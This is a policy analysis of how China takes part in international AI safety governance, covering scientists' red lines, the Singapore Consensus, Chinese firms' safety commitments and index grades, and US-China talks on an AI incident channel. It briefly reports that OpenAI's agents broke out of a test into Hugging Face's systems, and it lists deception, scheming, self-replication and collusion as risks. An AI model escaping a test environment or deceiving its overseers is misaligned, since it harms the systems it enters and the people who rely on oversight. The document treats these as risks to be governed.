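- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious harm
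- mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

Some of these lines overlap with the severe risks that ministers named in Seoul two months later. Chinese scientists had therefore signed something more specific than the text their government did not join.

In Venice that September, the participants turned to enforcement. They proposed that developers be required to show that their models do not cross red lines, that governments prepare together for AI emergencies, and that researchers develop ways to check compliance across borders. In Shanghai in July 2025, they again asked governments to set red lines that others could verify.

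These proposals go much further than anything in the summit declarations, and the participants could make them because they did not have to carry them out. No government has adopted the five red lines as a set, but the idea has spread a little. Yao and Xue were among the leading figures in CnAISDA, whose founders also called for red lines.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government took a third approach and asked scientists what research to do next. On 26 April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Xue and Zhang helped plan the event with Bengio, Russell and others, and Zeng and Ng also contributed. Staff from AI companies, governments and civil society groups took part as well.

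The participants sorted the research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. They also argued that competing companies and countries share an interest in some of this work and could do it together without giving away an advantage. Bucknall and colleagues had applied similar reasoning to geopolitical rivals that same month.

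"Consensus" means something looser here than in the Dialogues. The organisers began with existing lists of priorities from organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and NIST, then revised the text over several rounds of feedback to capture points of broad agreement. Listed contributors do not necessarily agree with every sentence. Chinese scientists helped to shape the result, but the starting material came largely from Britain and the United States.

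A second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, followed in August 2026. Its contributors include four people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is a member of CnAISDA. They also include an official from India's technology ministry and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, all four of which belong to the Network.

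This comes close to what Adan and colleagues had in mind when they proposed observer status for Chinese institutes in the Network. Members of the Network and a Chinese laboratory contributed to the same technical document without anyone first having to decide China's status. Singapore was well placed to host the exercise because it belongs to the Network and was considering an invitation to WAICO. The contributors discussed research priorities but did not test a model together.

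### Can scientists agree where governments cannot?

Supporters of this route can point out that Chinese and Western scientists have worked on the same report through three editions, and have agreed on dangers, red lines and research priorities while their governments argued about chips and copied models. The work has also posed little security risk, because Bengio's writers review published research, and panel members who comment on drafts do not get access to unreleased models or files of weapons questions.

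Bengio hopes that shared evidence will eventually persuade governments to cooperate. Speaking to Transformer as a researcher and not as the report's chair, he argued that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest" because each wants the others to follow rules. He compared this with the management of nuclear risks. The comparison only partly supports his case, because nuclear rivals did limit their weapons but needed treaties and ways of checking compliance, which scientists could only help to prepare.

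The best-known objection is that Chinese academics are not independent of the state. Zeng needed a government nomination to join the panel, and Yao and Zhang work at a state university. Drexel suspected that officials had cleared the Chinese scientists' paper of October 2023. Yao and Zhang's call for a national safety institute went beyond official policy without opposing it. None of these scientists seems to have publicly opposed a decision by Beijing on AI safety, which would be the real test of independence.

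But a scientist whose statements officials have approved can still be useful, because those statements can show foreign governments what Beijing will tolerate. The panel was also never meant to consist only of independent scientists. The United States sent Commerce Department officials and the EU sent someone from its AI Office, while China sent a professor. The more serious problem is that Beijing could probably end the cooperation when it chose. American researchers kept writing the report after Washington withdrew, but Yao and Ng probably could not do the same if Beijing told them to stop.

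Critics are right that scientific agreement binds nobody, but that is part of why agreement was possible. The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies, the Singapore Consensus lists research topics, and participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety cannot enforce red lines. Scientists can still influence what officials think is worth discussing, as they may have done with CnAISDA, but they cannot delay a model, open a laboratory to inspectors or promise that a company will share its test results.

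The three channels also overlap too much to count as three separate agreements. Bengio and Zhang have had prominent roles in all of them, and Yao in two, and the organisers have mostly invited people who already take catastrophic risks seriously. The Chinese company staff who, by Graylin's account, give little thought to losing control of a model rarely come to these meetings, and the same is true of many Western engineers and officials. The statements are good evidence that a group of eminent scientists in both countries sees the dangers in much the same way, but much weaker evidence of what the people who build and regulate the models believe.

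## Chinese AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

Three Chinese companies signed the AI safety commitments that Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in 2024, and 22 had signed a Chinese counterpart by July 2025. Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety plan by a fixed date.

### What companies promised in Seoul

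On 21 May 2024, the two governments hosting the AI Seoul Summit announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Leaders at the summit agreed on their own texts the same day. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, provides the full text of the companies' commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how it chose them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the Paris summit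 in February 2025.

The UK government stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, nobody enforces the promise, and companies can withhold commercially sensitive details.

Two definitions matter especially for Chinese signatories. Companies promised to share more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", meaning the government of the country where each company has its headquarters. A Chinese signatory could therefore keep this promise by sharing its confidential findings with Beijing, without sharing them with Britain's institute. The commitments also cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a company whose best model is several months behind the leaders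 could argue that it has no frontier model.

### Who signed

Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the first 16. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu ranked third in China among suppliers of language models to businesses. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Singer thinks their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested, but he does not say why they stayed out.

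Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign in time for the Paris summit. Ten days after his article, on 7 February 2025, MiniMax and 01.AI signed along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. That brought the total to 20. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed.

### The Chinese counterpart

In December 2024 CAICT announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, signed by 17 Chinese companies. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led the work. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, ByteDance's cloud business and two state telecoms operators among the signatories. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, so every Chinese company on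 the Seoul list has signed both sets of commitments.

The companies made six promises. They would:

- set up a safety team with a named leader
- test models before releasing or updating them
- protect training and user data
- secure the hardware and software that their systems run on
- tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks
- do research on the safety of newer applications, such as AI agents

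| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | "Severe" risks from frontier models, which each company identifies for itself | Data and infrastructure security, reliability in fields such as health and finance, bias, and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |
| Thresholds | Each company sets and explains the points at which risk becomes intolerable | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no action attached |
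| Outside testing | Attack tests by outsiders as well as staff, and outside evaluations considered "as appropriate" | Attack tests by specialists before release, with no mention of outsiders |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025, then public reporting on how the company applies it | Safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks, with no framework or deadline |
| Consequences | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds, but no penalty for breaking the promise | No promise to stop and no penalty |

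Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones because the two texts are so similar, with some identical wording. He argues that Chinese officials often start a project at home before joining a similar one abroad, because an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if it has Chinese roots. His other example is Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which came just before the Bletchley summit.

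The biggest difference from the Seoul text is the missing thresholds. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, a few years after a harsh crackdown on technology companies. Commercial strategy may be another reason. Developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public, so Chinese companies that publish theirs would have to apply any threshold before release, and a strict one could end their open releases. The Chinese signatories did promise "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects, which the Seoul text does not cover, but did not say what those would be.

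CAICT published a revised version in July 2025 at CnAISDA's session of the Shanghai conference. Concordia AI reported that the first five promises stayed the same. In the sixth, companies now agreed to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, but the promise no longer mentioned agents or robots, and nobody had defined the new terms. A seventh promise committed companies to take part in international discussions on AI safety. Five more companies had signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo and the telecoms company ZTE. Moonshot and StepFun had still not signed, although a StepFun co-founder, Zhu Yibo, had signed that month's statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

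In March 2025, CAICT had also started collecting examples of how companies were keeping their promises. Its website summarised 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found fairly generic and of little help in judging any one company.

### What the companies have published

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counts 12 companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. None was Chinese. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies that signed voluntary safety commitments but have not published a framework, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

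The 12 companies that had published frameworks were all among the 17 non-Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, and none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Of the four companies that joined in February 2025, Nvidia and Magic published frameworks, while the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI did not. The publishers also included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but not the French company Mistral.

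The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, though they had never promised one.

Chinese companies had a model to copy. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written for any developer of general-purpose models. It sets red lines, and early-warning indicators that should come before them, for seven kinds of risk:

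- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs out of human control
- deception and scheming by models
- self-replication
- collusion

A technical report published with the framework tested 18 leading models for signs that they had reached any of its red lines. Concordia AI, a co-author, called the framework China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia AI has an interest in that claim, but it is consistent with METR's list. The framework covers more kinds of risk than many Western companies' frameworks do. But the laboratory signed neither set of commitments, and it has no evident power to make companies adopt its red lines.

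The companies' own model documents contain little about severe risks. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute looked for evidence that each company had tested its main model for dangerous capabilities. It found no account of biological, chemical or cyber risk tests for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.AI released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but gave no details of what it had tested.

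Z.AI and Anthropic also used the CyberGym test for different purposes. It measures whether a model can find weaknesses in real open-source software. Anthropic used it, alongside UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, to assess the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7. Z.AI reported GLM-5's score of 43.2 per cent as a public benchmark result, not as part of a risk assessment. Anthropic also had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts assess how much Opus 4.7 could help someone make a known weapon.

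Chinese companies may test more than they publish. They file security assessments with regulators, and CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. But the Seoul signatories promised to show the public what they were doing, which private tests do not do.

### How independent graders scored them

The 2026 index is the most detailed independent comparison of Chinese and Western developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Zeng Yi, then gave letter grades against fixed standards, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades for each area and then averaged the area scores, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

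| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Signed Seoul commitments | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | F | C- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | Yes | Yes |
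| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Yes | No |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment but did better on current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks outsiders run on the models. Z.AI and Alibaba scored above Meta and xAI in that category, and reviewers called Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected. Z.AI and Alibaba may therefore be doing more about current harms than their overall scores suggest.

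The index is biased towards companies that disclose more, because the institute relies mainly on public information and admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Some indicators also suit Western companies better, such as whether a company reports under a G7 scheme, although the institute noted that the Chinese companies are not based in G7 countries. It tried to compensate by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese AI rules, but they still attributed much of the Chinese companies' scores to their regulatory environment. One reviewer described leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance as "complete passivity".

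Z.AI was the most open of the three. It was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and reviewers credited it with some useful arrangements for handling incidents. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. No other company in the index had a corporate leader sign. But the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had found that leaders at Z.AI and three Western companies spoke openly about existential risk without turning this into measurable safety plans. Z.AI's overall grade then fell from D to D-.

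### Have Western signatories kept their word?

Western companies have published safety frameworks more reliably than they have followed them. The commitments also vary a good deal. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. Nvidia and Cohere focused more on risks in particular uses than on catastrophic risks.

Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why in public, but it contains no exception for cases where a competitor carries on.

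These conditions give Western companies an interest in what Chinese developers do. If a company may relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, it could cite a strong Chinese model with no published framework as a reason to do so. It could equally cite an American rival, so it would be unfair to blame Chinese companies for the retreat. But persuading Chinese companies to publish frameworks might remove one excuse for relaxing safeguards.

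Western signatories have therefore mostly kept the promise to publish, and Chinese signatories have broken it. The gap is much smaller on the promise to stop, because several Western companies have weakened that promise and the Chinese companies have not shown how they would apply it.

### Did signing abroad change what Chinese companies do?

The best evidence that the Seoul commitments had some effect in China is the Chinese text that followed seven months later. Singer's argument that the Seoul text inspired it is convincing because the two share wording, and AI Frontiers also reported a close match. The organisers' outreach to Chinese companies may have helped, but the Seoul text was public, so CAICT could have borrowed from it without an invitation. The Shanghai framework also resembles those that Western companies had already published.

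There is much less sign of an effect on the companies' conduct. If signing in Seoul had changed how Zhipu worked, its record should be clearly better than Alibaba's, but their scores on the index are almost identical, even though Zhipu's score includes credit for signing. Zhipu is more open than Alibaba in some ways, but a company that was already more open would have been more likely to sign.

Domestic rules explain the pattern better. Chinese companies must register their algorithms, assess the security of their services before releasing them and label AI-generated content. Regulators can suspend a service and, for serious breaches, impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. A national standard on generative AI security is formally voluntary, but companies follow it because regulators use it to judge whether they have obeyed the binding rules.

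No binding national rule in China deals explicitly with frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. A draft Shanghai standard lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among models' dangerous abilities, but it specifies tests only for help with cyberattacks. Chinese companies therefore have strong reasons to control what their models say and to work on everyday harms, but little legal reason to test whether the models could help someone build a weapon. Their results in the index roughly match these incentives.

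Law also explains some of the Western companies' better record. California now requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the EU has a code of practice with similar expectations. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching American and European deadlines. But law cannot be the whole explanation, because some companies published frameworks before any law required it, and Anthropic did so before the Seoul summit. Reputation, customers and employees who care about safety probably mattered too.

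The Chinese commitments may become more influential. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same industry alliance drew up recommendations and a voluntary pledge that, according to Singer, formed the basis for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 commitments develop in the same way, vague promises about "frontier fields" could become testing requirements that regulators enforce. The industry ministry's backing makes that more plausible than it would be for a purely private pledge.

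No Chinese signatory has published a framework with risk thresholds and delayed a release because of them. If Zhipu did so, that would be good evidence that signing commitments abroad can change a company's conduct. For now, a foreign government that wants Chinese companies to test for severe risks would probably achieve more by persuading Chinese regulators to require the tests than by collecting more signatures.

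## The direct channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China talk about AI directly, so Washington can raise company testing with the leaders who oversee Chinese regulators. These talks are the narrowest way of including China because no other country takes part. They also need no host or guest list.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides wanted to continue the talks but announced no agreement.

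Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was probably easy to make, since neither president is likely to have wanted a machine to launch missiles. It also gave neither side a way to check on the other. Still, it covered a military use of AI, a subject the Bletchley signatories had left out, and it concerned one clearly defined decision.

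According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second round of the dialogue never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The channel had stopped after one meeting. China still had a nominee on the panel of the International AI Safety Report, so at least one of the wider arrangements outlasted the direct channel.

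### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but does not mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

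Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump said on the way home that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". The Fudan researchers noted that Bessent described talks focused on terrorists and criminals rather than on what the two states do themselves. This focus made the dialogue easier to start but left out the hardest subject.

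Each side also attributed the talks to the other's weakness. Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Asia Times (2026) reported that by July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead. The two explanations conflict, but each probably made the talks easier to defend at home.

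### Washington, September 2026

Reuters reported in early September, citing two people briefed on the plans, that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). He proposed in Manhattan on 20 September that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. The negotiators did not discuss chip export controls, and Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

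Xi then came to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that by 26 September both governments had announced a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits would next meet by November. It also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's written account of the leaders' next meeting still used the term "artificial intelligence".

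This is the firmest of the year's agreements because both governments announced the same channel, but its scope is less clear. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

An incident from July 2026 shows why the two governments might want such a channel. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Chinese investigators would have seen an attack coming from American computers and might have thought it was deliberate. With a direct channel, Washington could quickly explain that a test had gone wrong and say whether the developer had stopped it. A commentary from Tsinghua University argues that governments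 with little trust in each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

However, a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. The recipient would need enough technical detail to check the story, and that detail might expose a weakness in the model or in the sender's defences. The sender also has to learn of the incident in time, which depends on what its companies report. The other government must also be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

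### What became of the incident channel

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover rapid warnings of serious incidents, ways to assess advanced models before release, and human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that he wanted to use the Shenzhen talks to work out how the two countries would warn each other and to share ways of testing advanced systems. In mid-November the incident mechanism was still not operating, and the two governments had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

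By 4 December neither government had announced that the mechanism was working. There was no public sign of the separate dialogue session that the White House had promised by November, although officials may have counted the talks around Shenzhen as that session. The plan to share testing methods had not produced a published document.

A voluntary American accord on AI companies' internal controls could eventually help the channel. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to announce a process for keeping models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways". The channel would have to carry reports of such incidents. However, CNA's report does not mention China, and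 the accord does not settle what Washington would pass on.

It is also unclear who would do the work. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, mainly handle economic matters, and neither runs a body that tests models. Asia Society describes a June 2026 executive order that began to set up classified testing of models' cyber abilities, but calls the process voluntary, contested and incomplete. American officials would therefore be negotiating shared methods with China before they had settled their own domestic arrangements.

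### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. According to Beijing's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The passage on AI does not mention military decisions.

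Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on much more, namely that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, as VOA noted, and Beijing does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied it. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

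Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. Only the first version would clearly cover an air-defence system that picks its own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The two governments would also have to decide how much a person must do. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved but adds little safety. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to depend on such recommendations under the pressure of war.

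Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had just said at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are consistent if he objects mainly to rules that many countries write together.

| Meeting | Washington's written account | Beijing's published account | Reported by American officials in speech only |
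|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI | A government dialogue on AI | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | Incident channel; dialogue to meet by November; a new name for AI | Incident channel | Little beyond the written account |
| Shenzhen, November | Nothing on military AI | Closer coordination on safety; AI under human control | Humans in military decisions; "joint guardrails" |

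Bessent's account of Shenzhen may well be true, since Xi had already accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons. But Bessent had led the talks and was listing the successes of a trip that journalists thought had produced few. Until Beijing publishes the same commitment, other governments should treat his account as an American report of a conversation.

### The San Francisco declaration and the chip rule

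Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners agreed to protect their AI supply chains together, without China. They met as part of Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that the State Department launched in December 2025. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints their agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, and lists the nine partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026) counts 26 signatories in the whole group, so fewer than half signed this declaration.

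The ten governments want to protect "sensitive technologies", which they define to include the goods, software, materials and knowledge that go into AI, and "critical infrastructure", which includes ports, energy and computer networks. They resolved to create working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on security and resilience. Their declaration is not binding. It refers to "hostile actors" without naming China, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government.

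When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said that it did not aim to isolate any one country. The timing of the new rule on chips in overseas data centres is hard to reconcile with that statement. Tseng says that the Commerce Department released the rule on the day of the signing (other reports give 16 November), and it took effect on the day Trump met Xi.

On 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" or divide along ideological lines. Asked whether Xi would raise the declaration with Trump, she said only that the two sides were in communication. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After the summit, the official newspaper Science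 and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

The complaint fairly describes who is in the group, but the partners have reasons to want other suppliers. The Standard cites International Energy Agency data that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and the White House had to negotiate over rare-earth shortages in May. Washington and Beijing both use supply chains as leverage.

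Xi still met Trump and asked for closer work on AI safety despite the declaration and the chip rule. This suggests that a government can keep China out of a supply-chain pact and talk to it about AI accidents in the same week. It is less clear how long this can last. The Fudan researchers called chips the most verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in their AI dialogue, so Chinese analysts may not see chips and AI safety as separate subjects. Resentment over chips could also explain why Beijing has put so little about AI in writing, though this is a guess.

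### Does the channel replace a seat in the wider forums?

Supporters of two-party talks can argue that the wider forums include too many countries with little to contribute, and that only the American and Chinese governments could delay the leading models. Military AI is also easier to discuss in private, and WAICO's founding agreement excludes the subject entirely. A Chinese expert quoted by Concordia AI called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and proposed narrower work: technical exchanges on evaluation, scenario exercises, agreed terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. The two governments could start on all of these without a treaty.

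This argument is convincing for crisis messages. A warning about a runaway model has to arrive within hours, and it would be odd to send it first to ten institutes or the General Assembly. The channel also gives China a regular hearing with the government that controls the chips it wants, which no summit has done.

The argument is much weaker for testing methods. If the United States shares such methods with China, it will be doing with Beijing what it would not do in the Network, whose organisers did not invite China in 2024. The security risks of sharing elicitation techniques would apply too. The Network has already published guidance on testing, and Singapore, Britain and others have experience that Treasury officials lack. If Washington and Beijing invent a separate method, evaluators elsewhere may have to work with two. The two governments could start from the Network's guidance, though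 Beijing might resist a text it did not help write.

The direct channel is also fragile. It lapsed in 2025 when one government changed, and in 2026 it has depended heavily on two leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they were "never going to have a problem" while they were both in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A summit host can hold a meeting whether or not Washington and Beijing are on good terms. India held one in February 2026, and both governments endorsed its declaration.

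The direct channel adds to China's place in the wider forums but does not replace it. It suits incidents and military questions, where speed and secrecy matter. Common tests and definitions need many users, so a deal between two governments is a poor way to settle them.

### What third countries lose

The most immediate loss for third countries is information. If Beijing found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese open-weight model, it might tell Washington, but nothing announced so far would oblige either government to tell Brazil or Kenya, where people may be running the same model. American allies would probably hear sooner. Summit texts are weak, but they are public. Third countries have had to learn about the Shenzhen understanding from a television interview, which makes it hard to hold either side to it.

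Other countries would also have less say over the rules. Bessent said in May that the United States would put American "best practices" and "values" on AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Most countries would receive the result without having discussed it. Beijing has done little to offer an alternative. According to a September commentary from Tsinghua University, China had set out no clear agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of it. The commentary also warned that the rest of the world had a strong interest in the dialogue's success. The two powers have talked about misuse, incidents and weapons, while governments at the UN dialogue in Geneva ranked help with building AI capacity first.

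However, other countries would also gain from anything that made a war between the two less likely, and some have their own channels to both. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a separate dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation with Chinese leaders, according to The Standard. Six of the Network's ten members signed the declaration (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States), so several governments already test models and protect supply chains with Washington while still talking to Beijing. Smaller states with no safety institute and no chips to sell have few such options, so a public forum that includes both powers matters more to them. If they lost that forum, Washington and Beijing could make up for much of the loss by publishing what they agree.

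## Comparing the cases: wide forums against deep ones

The direct channel between Washington and Beijing involves two governments, the Network has ten members, and nearly 90 governments and organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Many scholars of international relations expect forums to require less of their members as they grow. If they are right, governments that let China in may have to accept weaker agreements; otherwise, leaving China out may gain them very little.

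### Why a wider agreement may be shallower

In the early 1990s several scholars found that governments mostly kept their treaty promises even when nobody punished violations, and concluded that advice and openness mattered more than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suspected that governments kept their promises because the promises were easy. They imagined a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts and finds that orchestras with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals play as cleanly as the others. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

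They therefore judged a treaty by its depth, or how much it changes what states do. Deeper treaties need stronger penalties, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to hold both to a 5 per cent cut, but even threatening to end it for ever cannot hold them to a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

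A group might avoid this problem by admitting only states that will rarely want to break the rules. The members could then set a higher standard and enforce it, which might explain why many demanding agreements have few members. Downs and colleagues answered "We do not know" to the question of whether states have to choose between a wide agreement and a deep one.

### When the trade-off disappears

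Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off depends on an often unstated assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose 11 states, ranked from most to least committed, vote on a single pollution limit. If all of them join, they will choose the limit the sixth state prefers. If only the five most committed join, they will choose the stricter limit the third prefers.

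Gilligan replaced the vote with bargaining, in which one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. In one of his examples, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among all five cuts the total from 6 to about 2.2, while a treaty among the four cuts it only to about 3.5. When the fifth country is outside the treaty, it still emits 2 units, and the other four also cut less. When it joins, its cuts make the treaty more attractive to the others, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts.

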